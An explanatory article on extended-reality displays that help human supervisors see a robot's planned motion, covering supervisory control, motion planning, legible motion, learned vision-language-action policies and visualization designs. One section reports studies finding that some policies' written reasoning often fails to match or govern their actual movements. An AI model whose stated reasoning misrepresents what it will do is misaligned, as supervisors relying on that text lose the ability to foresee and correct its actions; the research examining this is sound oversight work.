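# Extended reality displays of robot intent, reachability and plan validity for human supervisors

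## How people supervise robots, and what a headset adds

Extended reality (XR) covers augmented, mixed and virtual reality, which add computer graphics to a person's view of the world or replace that view. Roboticists use XR to show people information that is normally hidden in a robot's software, such as its next motion, the space its arm can reach or the objects its sensors have detected. Augmented reality (AR), which many papers call mixed reality, draws these graphics over the user's view of the real workspace, so a planned path appears in the air beside the arm that will follow it. Virtual reality (VR) shows a fully computer-drawn scene, and people mostly use it to oversee a robot in another place.

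A supervisor oversees an autonomous robot and may approve, correct or stop it. Other people near the robot, such as a co-worker who only needs to keep clear of it, want different things from a display. A display is valuable to a supervisor to the extent that it helps prevent mistakes. A supervisor may enjoy using a headset and understand everything it shows, but still fail to stop the robot in time.

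In a simple example, a robot arm with a reach of 0.85 m stands on a workbench. It picks up a part at one end of the bench, carries it past some boxes and sets it down in a tray at the other end. A worker sometimes comes by to take a box away or leave a new one. The supervisor stands a few metres away and can stop the arm or change its instructions.

### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave this arrangement its standard description. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes his strict definition, in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop" through the machinery that does the work. A control loop is a repeating cycle of measuring, comparing the measurement with a target, and acting to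 reduce the difference. A crane driver who sees the load drift and moves a lever is closing the loop by hand. On the bench, the supervisor chose the tray and looks up now and then, while the arm's controller closes the loop by reading the angle of each joint many times a second and adjusting the motors.

*Human–Robot Interaction* (Sheridan, 2016) traces robots from arms for handling nuclear waste, which a person controlled continuously, to machines that use artificial intelligence under human supervision. In the late 1970s, Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was working on the step between the two, for undersea use. An operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt by recording a short program to grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm repeated the steps. The operator could take over by pulling on the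 control stick, or press a stop button that kept the arm still until the operator gave a further signal.

Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated essay, divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. At the bench, the supervisor plans by deciding that the part should go in the tray, programs the arm by entering that goal, and monitors the arm as it carries the part. If something looks wrong, such as the arm swinging towards a box, the supervisor has to work out whether the arm is about to hit the box or is just taking an odd route round it. The supervisor then intervenes if necessary and if there is time. Afterwards, the supervisor may learn that this arm tends to cut corners on the left side of the bench.

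Letting the computer run the control loop spares the supervisor most of the effort but also removes direct feedback. The crane driver feels every error immediately because they have to correct it. A supervisor has to infer what the controller is doing, and what it will do next, from the arm's visible movement or a display. XR displays mainly support monitoring and diagnosis. It is harder to determine whether they also improve intervention.

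### From a goal to a motion

What a display can show depends on what the robot's software has already computed. For a conventional arm, the software works through its computations in a fairly fixed order. *ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source XR toolkit that exposes most of these steps to the user and relies on MoveIt, a widely used package for planning arm motions.

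The first step is to set a goal pose, which is the position and orientation the arm's tool should have when the motion ends. Three numbers specify the position and three more specify the orientation. In ERUPT, the user sets the goal by dragging the tool of a virtual arm into place.

Next the software has to find joint angles that put the tool there. A function *f*, determined by the lengths and layout of the arm's links, turns a list of joint angles *q* into a tool pose. Computing *f*(*q*) is easy. Inverse kinematics is the reverse problem of finding a *q* such that *f*(*q*) = *x* for a given pose *x*. There may be several answers, because an arm can often hold its tool in the same pose with its elbow up or down. There may also be none, for example if the tray stands a full metre from the base of the bench arm.

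A set of joint angles that reaches the tray may still put the elbow through a box, so the software computes where every link of the arm would be and tests whether any of them overlaps an obstacle. The obstacles are shapes in a model of the world, which MoveIt calls the planning scene. ERUPT's users can add simple shapes to it by hand, and the headset can supply rough bounding boxes for furniture from a scan of the room. If the worker sets down a new box and nothing updates the model, the collision check will pass motions that go through the box.

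The planner then looks for a path, which is a sequence of joint positions that takes the robot from its current posture to the goal without a collision. Many planners do this by trying many random postures, discarding those that collide and linking up the rest. Because the postures are random, such a planner may return two quite different routes for the same motion, which puzzles onlookers. ERUPT lets the user choose the planner and the time allowed, then reports either the number of waypoints on the path or an error code.

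A path has no timing. The software turns it into a trajectory, a sequence of joint positions with a time for each, by applying the joints' speed and acceleration limits. If joint *i* must turn by Δ*qᵢ* between two waypoints and has a maximum speed of *vᵢ*, the segment takes at least as long as the largest of the ratios |Δ*qᵢ*| / *vᵢ*. Suppose the base of the bench arm has to turn 90° and the elbow 30°, and both joints can turn at up to 180° per second. The base needs at least half a second and the elbow a sixth of a second, so the segment takes at least half a second, and the elbow slows down to match. Acceleration limits lengthen it further. The software sends the trajectory to the controller, which uses feedback to make the arm follow it.

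A person can step in between planning and execution. When ERUPT's planner succeeds, the headset shows a preview, in which a virtual arm runs through the motion while the real arm stays still until the user presses a button to execute. Ngui and colleagues evaluated the software's frame rate and communication delays, which must be acceptable for a preview to be usable. These measurements don't show how often a person catches a bad plan by watching a preview, which would need an experiment with people.

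Some newer robots skip most of this sequence. They use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into actions. The policy often produces only the next short stretch of movement, so the robot may never compute a complete trajectory to the tray, in which case a headset cannot preview the whole motion.

### Screens, projectors and headsets

Supervisors usually view a robot's plan on a monitor. Robot programmers use a viewer called RViz, which draws the arm, the obstacles and the planned path in a three-dimensional scene that the user can turn with a mouse. This setup is cheap, and several people can look at it together. But a flat picture loses depth, and Ngui and colleagues point out that an operator may have to look from many angles to grasp how the arm will move through the space. The supervisor must also look away from the arm to match each box on the screen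 to a box on the bench.

A projector mounted overhead removes the need to look away. It can show the area the arm will sweep on the floor or table, where everyone present can see it without wearing a device. But a projector needs a surface to draw on. If the arm will carry a part 30 cm above the bench, the projector can mark the strip of bench underneath but can't show the height, which determines whether the part clears a box.

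An AR headset can draw the robot's path at its true height. It tracks the wearer's head and shows each eye a slightly different image, so the graphics appear to have a position and depth in the room. Some AR headsets have transparent lenses and add the graphics to the wearer's direct view. Others are closed and show the room through cameras on the front, a technique called passthrough. With both kinds, only the wearer sees the graphics, not the worker at the bench. A tablet held up to the scene gives a similar overlay on a flat screen, but it occupies a hand.

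A VR headset hides the room. This does not matter for a robot in a distant building, since the supervisor could not see the real workspace anyway, and VR lets them walk around a reconstruction of it. VR would be a poor choice beside a moving arm. Everything in the virtual scene comes from the robot's sensors and its model of the world, so the supervisor will not see an obstacle that is absent from both. Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the common practice is to use AR for a robot in sight and VR for one out of sight or absent. They also found that researchers rarely test the choice, and usually justify it by the general merits of the technology or by earlier use.

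Their own experiment did test it, with ten participants using a one-armed mobile robot to move a coffee cup and a sandwich between three tables in a mock home. Each person worked for ten minutes in AR, ten in VR, ten in a mostly virtual scene that kept simplified outlines of real surfaces, and ten with the freedom to switch. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration in AR than in VR or the mostly virtual scene. When they could switch, they grasped more objects than in VR. Time spent driving the robot and time spent working the arm did not differ significantly between conditions. The results support AR for a robot close by, but the group was small, and participants steered the arm themselves for much of the task and never had to notice that an autonomous robot was about to make a mistake.

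Many AR experiments with robots used Microsoft's HoloLens or HoloLens 2, which are transparent headsets. Neither has been in production since December 2024, according to Microsoft's *HoloLens 2 release notes*, and Magic Leap no longer sells the Magic Leap 2, a transparent rival. Ngui and colleagues and Tornberg and colleagues both used the Meta Quest 3, a passthrough headset. It was still on sale in the United States in September 2026 from about $600, alongside the cheaper Quest 3S and Valve's $1,059 Steam Frame, according to Hawkins (2026) in *4 Affordable VR Headsets You Should Try Instead Of The Steam Frame*.

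### Measuring what a supervisor knows

In the same essay on automation, Sheridan urged researchers to watch what people do rather than what they say they do or like. Questionnaire answers are still the easiest data to collect in a headset study. Two ideas from psychology help describe what else an experiment might measure.

The first is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Level 1, perception, is noticing the relevant things, such as a new box on the bench. Level 2, comprehension, is understanding what they mean together, here that the box is in the arm's path. Level 3, projection, is foreseeing what will happen next, here that the arm will hit the box in about two seconds unless something changes. A preview is meant to support level 3 directly by drawing the future motion. It can still fail at level 1 if the supervisor focuses so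 much on the drawn path that they miss the real box.

The second is sensitivity, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime". It measures how well someone tells dangerous cases from safe ones, separately from any tendency to answer "dangerous". Suppose an experimenter shows a supervisor 20 previews that end in a collision and 20 that do not. The hit rate is the share of dangerous previews that the supervisor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe previews that the supervisor flags by mistake. Then

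*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A person who flags safe and dangerous previews equally often has a *d'* of zero.

The correction matters because a higher hit rate does not always mean better discrimination. A supervisor who flags 16 of the 20 dangerous previews and 4 of the 20 safe ones has rates of 0.80 and 0.20, and a *d'* of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Another flags 19 of the dangerous previews but also 12 of the safe ones, which gives a *d'* of 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.39. The second supervisor catches more collisions by objecting more readily, but is worse at telling dangerous previews from safe ones. A display that turned the first supervisor into the second would have made people more cautious without making them more discerning. That could still be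 worthwhile where a collision does serious harm and a needless stop does little, so a careful study reports both rates along with *d'*. In small studies, a supervisor may flag every dangerous preview, and because *z* is infinite at a hit rate of exactly 100 per cent, researchers have to adjust the counts slightly before computing *d'*.

### Five conditions for better oversight

Even a high *d'* does not stop a robot. For a display to improve oversight of the bench arm, five things have to hold.

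1. The display matches what the robot will do. If the software replans after drawing the preview, the supervisor has approved a motion that the arm will not make.
2. The supervisor sees it in the right place. This depends on registration, the alignment of drawn graphics with the real objects they refer to. A path drawn 5 cm too high appears to clear a box that the arm will hit.
3. The supervisor judges it correctly, telling the plan that will end in a collision from the one that merely looks awkward.
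4. The supervisor is attending, and acts in time. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers more than half its own reach during a single second of hesitation.
5. The robot obeys. A stop command has to get through to the controller and the arm has to brake, and a correction has to change the plan that the arm then follows.

All five conditions must hold at once, which may not happen often even if each one usually holds. If each held nine times in ten and failures were independent, all five would hold together only about 59 per cent of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since a supervisor who has seen several misplaced previews may well stop looking at them. Even so, strong results on one condition cannot stand in for the rest. An experiment that sits people in front of a preview, gives them nothing else to do and asks whether the arm will hit the box can measure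 the third condition well, but it cannot test the fourth because it ensures that everyone is watching.

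## What counts as a robot's intent

A robot's intent is what its software has set it to do next, expressed as a goal, a path or a timed motion. The word refers to this data and doesn't imply wishes or awareness. A display can reproduce the data correctly, incorrectly or only in part, and whether a preview matches what the robot will do depends on what the preview depicts.

### Goal, path, command and prediction

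Papers on robot displays use "intent" loosely for four things that can differ from one another. The goal is the state the robot should bring about, such as the part lying in the tray. The planned path, called a trajectory once it has times, is how the arm should move to get it there. The command is what the controller is sending to the motors now, such as a speed for each joint over the next few milliseconds. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, which depends on the boxes and the worker as well as on the plan. The goal, path and command are all intent, each covering a shorter time than the one before, but a prediction is not intent because it can include events that nobody set the robot to bring about, such as a collision.

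Suppose the headset draws a ring round the tray and a line showing the arm's planned route to it. If the planner then finds a quicker route behind the boxes and the software switches to it without redrawing the line, the ring still marks the right goal but the line shows the wrong route. Even when the line is right, the controller may be holding the arm still because a safety sensor has detected the worker. A virtual arm that runs through the motion on schedule will then reach the tray before the real one has moved. An arrow showing the current command can mislead too. If the arm swings left round a box before turning right to the tray, the arrow correctly points left, and a supervisor may conclude that the arm is heading for the wrong end of the bench.

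If the drawn line passes through a new box that is missing from the software's model, it still shows the robot's intent correctly, because the arm will try to follow it. But the line is wrong as a prediction, because the arm will hit the box and probably stop. The supervisor is still better off with this line than with the ring alone, because seeing the line overlap the box warns them of the collision.

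### How researchers have used the term

In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) wrote that the term "lacks a clear definition". They searched three databases for work on robots and intent, narrowed the results to 822 papers about communication and motion, and kept 77 after reading these and following up references. Many of the papers described robots that communicated several things at once, so the reviewers counted 172 separate "intents" and sorted them into four types.

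| Type | What a person learns from it | Example on the bench | Intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | What the robot will do | A line along the arm's coming path | 93 |
| Attention | That a movement is about to matter | A beep before the arm starts | 13 |
| State | The robot's condition, or what it has detected | A "paused" label, or outlines round detected boxes | 39 |
| Instruction | What the robot needs a person to do | A request to clear a box away | 27 |

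Only the motion type is intent in the strict sense. The other types help a person work out or prepare for what the robot will do, but they don't necessarily show how it will move. For example, a correct outline around a box does not show which way the arm will go around it.

The reviewers also recorded who each message was for. A collaborator shares the robot's task, a coworker has a separate task in the same workspace, and a bystander only crosses the robot's path. An observer mainly watches but "must be ready to intervene", and so is effectively a supervisor. Observers were the most common audience, with 47 papers and 94 intents, compared with 18 papers for collaborators, 17 for bystanders and 6 for coworkers.

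The count of 47 is based on the role each paper gave its human, often only implicitly, and not on whether the paper tested supervision. A study can make someone an observer and measure only whether an arrow was easy to understand. Most of the work also concerned robots unlike the bench arm. Mobile robots, including flying ones, appeared in 53 of the papers and robotic arms in 13.

Pascher and colleagues also distinguish between information that is registered in space and information that is not, which matters for headsets. A line in the air beside the arm is registered because its position carries part of the meaning, and so is an arrow pointing at the tray. Of the 172 intents, 105 were registered, with 74 marking a position and 31 giving only a direction. The other 67 were unregistered and consisted of words, symbols and signals such as a flashing light. Someone who reads "moving to tray"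 has to work out which tray is meant, while a ring around the tray would show them.

Head-worn displays showed 43 of the intents, and 38 of those were registered, so researchers were mostly using headsets for what they do best, which is drawing information in the workspace. "Registered" does not mean accurate here, and a ring drawn 5 cm from the tray still counts. The reviewers knew of no research comparing how well registered and unregistered information work, so in 2023 the advantage of drawing intent in the workspace was a plausible assumption that still needed a direct test.

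### Motion that reveals its goal

A robot can also convey its goal without a display, through the way it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early in the movement. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

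The conflict follows from a model in which observers expect efficient movement. The most predictable motion is then simply the cheapest, for example the shortest path. To infer an unknown goal, the observer considers how wasteful the movement so far would be for each candidate. In a simple version,

P(*g* | movement so far) ∝ P(*g*) · exp(−*D*(*g*) / *k*)

where P(*g*) is how likely goal *g* seemed beforehand. *D*(*g*) is the detour, meaning the extra distance the arm will have travelled if it is heading for *g* and goes straight there from now on. The constant *k* sets how much waste the observer expects.

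In this example, two trays sit side by side on the bench, 30 cm apart, and the tool starts 60 cm in front of them, midway between. Both trays are equally likely at the start, and *k* is 10 cm. If the arm heads straight for the right-hand tray, then after 15 cm of forward travel it could still turn to the left-hand tray with a total detour of only 2.4 cm, so the observer gives the right-hand tray a probability of just 56 per cent. If the arm instead swings out to the right until it is directly in line with that tray, the probability after the same forward travel is 71 per cent. The second movement is more legible because it gives the correct tray a higher probability, but less predictable because it is about 4 cm longer than the direct route.

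*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score for a whole movement of duration *T* towards a true goal *g*\*:

legibility = ∫₀ᵀ P(*g*\* | movement up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger early on, so a movement scores well if the observer reaches the right answer soon.

Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the optimised movement could stray from what people expect. Novices read the robot's goal better when the movement stayed within this limit, but when it went further they found it confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

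Legible motion suits the worker at the bench, who has no headset and can see which tray the arm is heading for. It is less useful to a supervisor because it reveals the goal but not the route, and only once the arm is moving, which leaves less time to stop it. A wide swing may also take the arm closer to a box. Che and colleagues, whose study Pascher and colleagues summarise, found that a vibrating bracelet conveyed a mobile robot's avoidance manoeuvre better than legible motion alone. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), little research had examined how legible motion affects the corrections people give a robot.

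### Intent in words

A robot can convey its intent through speech without a headset or a change to its motion. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) turns a planned trajectory into spoken sentences for a person receiving physical help, such as being fed. It starts from a camera image and a list of waypoints, each with a time, position, gripper state, speed and force. It splits the list into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact force starts or stops, or the tool pauses for more than two seconds. It then draws each segment on the camera image, using colour for speed and force, and passes the picture to a vision-language model, a neural network that can answer questions about images. A second language model writes one sentence per segment, covering the robot's aim, its movement and anything the person needs to do.

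The path in this system comes from the robot's real plan, but the vision-language model infers the goal from the shape of the path and the contents of the picture, with no information about the task. A sentence could therefore describe the movement correctly but give the wrong purpose.

Sixteen participants each completed 18 trials of feeding and simulated bathing and shaving with two robots. They heard CoRI's sentences, a stock sentence naming the nearest body part, or nothing. In questionnaires, they rated CoRI's communication as significantly clearer. However, they were receiving the help, and they were not asked to catch bad plans.

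CoRI's timing would be awkward at the bench because, after the opening sentence, each movement starts halfway through the sentence that describes it. If that sentence lasted four seconds, the supervisor would hear two seconds of it before the arm moved. At half a metre per second, the arm would have travelled a metre by the time the sentence ended.

### What a learned policy can show

Previews and CoRI's sentences both start from a plan that already exists. A learned policy may not have one. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take a network trained on images and text from the web and adapt it to output robot actions. As Kadam and Parsa explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLA that handles objects usually outputs an action chunk, a list of the next *H* actions:

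*A*ₜ = [*a*ₜ, *a*ₜ₊₁, …, *a*ₜ₊H₋₁]

It computes the chunk from the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and computes another.

The most direct way to show intent is to draw the next chunk of actions as a short line through the tool's upcoming positions. Chan and Kao (2026) tested a policy with ten-action chunks in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*. If the bench arm carries out 20 actions a second, a chunk of that length would cover half a second, or 25 cm of travel at half a metre per second. The supervisor would see the trip to the tray as a series of short lines, each replacing the last.

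Even a short line may show more motion than the robot is committed to. The policy in *REALM* (2025) predicted 64 steps but normally acted in chunks of 8. At 20 actions a second, a drawing of the full prediction would show 3.2 seconds of motion, of which only the first 0.4 seconds was settled. In *SentryVLA* (2026), the robot carried out only the first action of each chunk before computing a new chunk. The remaining actions are closer to a prediction than to intent, because the software never sends them to the motors. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) proposes varying how many actions the robot carries out from each chunk, so a display would need to redraw the boundary between settled and provisional motion for every chunk.

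Successive chunks can also be inconsistent. Some robots compute the next chunk while still carrying out the current one, which avoids pauses but can produce a jump where the two meet, as *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes. In a headset, the line would jump from one route to another. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that abrupt replanning and jitter can violate people's expectations even when the goal is legible.

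Other outputs extend further into the future. Some systems use one model to choose a subgoal and another to produce the actions. The subgoal may be a phrase such as "pick up the part", a two-dimensional path across the camera image, or a picture of how the scene should look when the step is complete. It covers the rest of the current step, perhaps several seconds, but a picture of the part in a tray, for example, doesn't show how the arm will get it there.

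Some models predict future camera images, which form a short video. Because the video covers the surroundings as well as the robot, it could in principle show a box toppling. It extends only as far ahead as the frames the model generates, and some models generate none while controlling a robot. FastWAM, for example, predicts video only during training, as Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

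A few models also generate written reasoning before they act, such as "the gripper is above the part, so grasp it now". This text can refer to the whole task and is the easiest output for a supervisor to read as an explanation, but it usually lacks exact positions or times.

### Whether the output governs the motion

A conventional controller follows the planned path, so an up-to-date drawing of that path shows what the arm will attempt. A learned policy is not guaranteed to act on its internal goals and reasoning, so displaying them may not show what the arm will attempt.

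Jiang and colleagues kept a scene fixed but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13 per cent. On real robots, two of the policies went for the original object in about 81 and 94 per cent of trials. This is probably because training data often pairs each scene with a single task, so a policy can succeed by recognising the scene. The instruction still had some influence, since replacing it with a random sentence cut one policy's success on a set of simulated tasks from 98 to about 12 per cent.

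The networks had not lost the new object's name either. In the two policies examined this way, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity identified the newly named object almost perfectly. If a headset used such a classifier to circle the "goal", it would circle the new object while the arm reached for the old one. Chan and Kao saw the same kind of failure in a different policy, which picked up the wrong block every time for two of their instructions. Nudging the policy towards the right block corrected both.

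Written reasoning can be just as loosely connected to the motion. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepThinkVLA, a policy that generates new reasoning before every ten-action chunk. Whenever the text described an upcoming grasp or release, the study checked whether the simulated gripper's fingers then moved more than 2 mm in the matching direction. They did in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and showed no detectable movement in 76.1 per cent. Some cases without movement may be harmless, since the arm can need several chunks to reach an object before grasping it. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After text describing an upcoming release, the gripper closed in 23.7 per cent of chunks and opened in 8.7 per cent.

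The same researchers replaced or removed the policy's reasoning and reran 100 simulated episodes. The policy succeeded in 86 per cent of episodes with its own reasoning, 89 per cent with correct reasoning, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no reasoning. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points.

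*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a stronger effect in the same model. The policy received a corrupted instruction along with reasoning text from a run with the correct one. On tasks where only language determines the goal, this restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. The two results are compatible because the reasoning text can steer the arm to the right object when nothing else in the input identifies it, but may matter little when the instruction already names it. For this model, displayed reasoning may indicate the goal fairly well but predict the next command poorly.

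Reasoning and planned trajectory were more closely linked in Alpamayo 1.5, another driving model that Karnik and colleagues tested. In one scene, the model's reasoning cited a green light that applied only to traffic going straight on, while the car's own left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted reasoning about the arrow, the model instead planned to slow towards a stop. In 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the model towards correct reasoning cut the share with a collision from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. A display of reasoning would therefore need separate testing for each model.

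A model's text can always match the robot's motion without explaining it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. A model may choose an action in some other way and still produce text that agrees with it. Researchers can test whether the text is faithful by changing it and checking whether the action changes to match. If they replace "keep lane" with "turn right", the planned path should turn right.

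Foutter and colleagues also used 200 driving samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after further training. The training often improved the planned path even where a human annotator judged the reasoning no better, or worse. A supervisor could still use unfaithful text as long as it matched the motion. But it may stop matching in situations unlike the training data, where a supervisor is most likely to have to step in.

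### Learned policies in a headset

No published study appears to have shown a supervisor a learned policy's output in a headset and measured whether the supervisor caught its mistakes. *SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its headset draws a bundle of paths, each a possible next chunk from the policy, but no robot is running. The wearer does the task by hand with a pair of grippers to produce training data for the policy. Markers show where the policy's predictions had differed from what people did. A bundle could be more useful to a supervisor than a single line because it would show when the policy's predictions were split, for example if half the paths led to one tray and half to another.

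Xu and colleagues collected data with and without the graphics, starting from the same policy each time. For folding clothes, the policy's success rate rose from 80 to 90 per cent after training on data collected with the graphics, and fell to 40 per cent after training on data collected without them. For stacking cubes, it rose from 40 to 55 per cent with the graphics and fell to 15 per cent without them. Because these figures measure the retrained policy, they show that the graphics led people to give more useful demonstrations, but not whether the wearers could tell a good predicted path from a bad one.

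The system also had a delay that would matter more for supervision than for collecting data. About 300 milliseconds passed between sending a camera image and receiving the predicted actions, and at 30 steps a second the wearer had moved on by about nine steps. If a moving robot's ten-action chunk reached a headset with the same delay and step rate, about nine of the ten displayed actions would already be in the past.

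## Showing planned motion in the workspace

With a conventional planner, a headset can draw the whole trajectory before the arm moves. A supervisor can't tell from the raw joint angles and times whether the elbow will hit a box, so the display's designer has to choose which parts of the motion to draw, and any choice omits some information.

### What each design shows and hides

The simplest design is a line that follows the tip of the tool from the start of the motion to the tray. It is quick to draw and covers little of the view, but it omits the rest of the arm. If the tool passes safely over one box while the elbow swings into another, the line doesn't show the collision. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) decided against the tool line for this reason in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, where they wanted to show the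 planned motion of a Baxter, a two-armed robot, to someone wearing a HoloLens.

Waypoints mark the places where a motion stops or turns. *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) presents NavPoints, a detailed waypoint design for a drone. According to VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, spheres connected by lines show the drone's upcoming destinations in order, and each sphere has a shadow on the floor directly below it. Two ring-shaped timers above each sphere show when the drone will arrive and when it will leave. Smaller spheres move along the lines at the speed the drone will fly.

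Straight lines between waypoints suit a drone that flies straight from one to the next, but they can be badly wrong for an arm, whose joints turn. Suppose the bench arm is stretched out to its full 0.85 m and only its base turns, by 90°, between two waypoints. The tool follows an arc whose midpoint is 25 cm further out than the straight line between the waypoints. To show the arm's motion correctly, the software has to compute many tool positions between the waypoints and draw a curve through them.

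Arrows show less and leave the view clearer. In Walker and colleagues' arrow design, an arrowhead flies the drone's exact route a set number of seconds ahead of it, trailing a line back to the drone. The wearer sees only the next stretch of the route. *ARviz* (2021), which describes an AR toolkit for robots, includes an arrow that runs from a wheeled robot to the point it is driving to. That arrow shows the direction and the goal, but it may pass straight through a table that the robot has to go around.

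A row of translucent copies of the arm, each in a pose that the arm will pass through, shows where the elbow will go as well as the tool. Rosen and colleagues used this design in their experiment and shaded the copies from light to dark so that the wearer could tell which way the arm would move. The design doesn't show the arm's path between copies. If eight evenly spaced copies cover a 1.4 m sweep of the tool, the tool positions are 20 cm apart, and a narrow box could stand between two copies without touching either, even though it is in the arm's path. Adding copies narrows the gaps but hides more of the bench. *ReachVox* (2025), a paper on planning robot motion in virtual reality, reports a pilot study with six people in which the copies helped participants see how much space the robot would take up, but also cluttered the view and covered important parts of the workspace.

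An animated copy of the robot avoids clutter by showing one pose at a time. It is also the only one of these designs that shows the full motion of every joint with its timing. Rosen and colleagues started with an animation, partly because it put the least load on the headset's processor. In early tests, people had to watch the loop several times to check the whole motion. Each replay takes time, and the viewer has to remember where parts such as the elbow were on the last pass.

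The last design is the swept volume, which is all the space that any part of the arm will occupy at any time during the motion:

*S* = ⋃ *A*(*q*(*t*)) for all *t* from 0 to *T*

Here *q*(*t*) is the list of joint angles at time *t*, *A*(*q*) is the space the arm fills at those angles, *T* is the duration, and the large ∪ means that the software merges these spaces into one volume, *S*. The arm will hit a stationary box if and only if the box overlaps *S*. The supervisor can therefore look for an overlap instead of imagining the movement. But the volume doesn't show order or time. If the worker reaches into its far end, the arm may arrive in half a second or in five seconds, or may already have passed. The volume is also so large that a solid drawing of it would hide most of the bench.

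Designers often replace the exact swept volume with a simpler shape, such as a cylinder around the robot. The simpler shape is easier to draw and recognise, but it includes space the arm will never enter. A supervisor who rejected every plan that had a box inside the cylinder would reject many safe plans.

VRROOM describes two other designs that Walker and colleagues tried but dropped after pilot tests. One put virtual walls around the drone's future path to keep people out of it, but the walls appeared and disappeared as the drone moved, which cluttered the view and confused people. The other drew the path on the floor and so did not show the drone's height, just as a projector cannot show height above the bench.

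### From a list of joint angles to a moving picture

The software that plans the motion and the software that draws it usually run on different machines and require different data. *ROS2MR* (Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of converting the data and measures the errors this introduces. The system takes trajectories from ROS 2, a framework that connects the programs on many research robots, and plays them on a Meta Quest 3 or Apple Vision Pro headset.

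First, a small program exports the planned motion to a text file containing the joint names, angles, times and, if the planner supplied them, joint speeds. A web page converts the file and stores the result online, and the headset downloads it. The converter matches the joints by name because different programs list them in different orders. If it applied the elbow's angles to the shoulder, the virtual arm would move smoothly but incorrectly.

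The next step is resampling. A planner may space its points closely or far apart, evenly or unevenly, while the headset application needs 30 frames a second. An application that simply showed one point per frame would play a motion with five points in a sixth of a second, however long the real motion takes. The converter therefore works out the joint angles at each frame time from the points on either side. If a joint is at angle *q*ᵢ at one point and *q*ᵢ₊₁ at the next, and *s* is the fraction of the time between them that has passed, the simplest estimate is a straight line:

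*q* = (1 − *s*) *q*ᵢ + *s* *q*ᵢ₊₁

The converter uses this formula when the file contains no speeds. When it does, the converter uses a cubic curve that also matches the speeds *v*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ₊₁ at the two points, which are Δ*t* apart:

*q* = (2*s*³ − 3*s*² + 1) *q*ᵢ + (*s*³ − 2*s*² + *s*) Δ*t* *v*ᵢ + (3*s*² − 2*s*³) *q*ᵢ₊₁ + (*s*³ − *s*²) Δ*t* *v*ᵢ₊₁

Suppose the base of the bench arm starts from rest and, after two seconds, has turned 20° and is turning at 20° per second. The cubic formula puts it at 5° after one second, which is correct for steady acceleration, while the straight line puts it at 10°. With the arm stretched out, that difference moves the tip by about 7 cm.

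Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues tested the converter on an eight-second motion of six joints. With speeds supplied, the typical error (the root mean square over all joints and frames) was about 0.00003°, even when the file held only five points, two seconds apart. Without speeds, the same five points gave a typical error of 0.85° and a largest error of 2.4°. An error of 0.85° in the base joint of the bench arm would put the tip of the outstretched arm off by about 13 mm. Spacing the points more closely also reduced the error, to about 0.0001° with 401 points and no speeds.

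The result with speeds was nearly perfect partly because the test motion was itself a cubic curve, which the cubic formula reproduces exactly apart from rounding, as the researchers point out. The errors without speeds affected only timing. All six joints followed the same curve at different scales, so they sped up and slowed down together, and a straight line between points kept the virtual arm on its correct path but put it ahead of schedule or behind. A supervisor checking a row of copies for collisions would lose nothing. In a real plan, the elbow may start moving after the base does, and then straight lines between widely spaced points can shift the path itself.

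The converter also makes small changes to timing. It removes any wait before the first point, so a motion that begins after a two-second pause starts at once in the headset. It moves each opening or closing of the gripper to the next frame, so a command at 0.51 seconds showed up at 0.533, and it can miss a very brief command. The robot's own controller may also compute the motion between points differently, because the standard ROS 2 controller can use accelerations to produce a smoother curve when the planner supplies them, and the converter ignores them. Berrezueta-Guzman and colleagues did not time the playback in a headset, run the motions on a robot or test the system with users.

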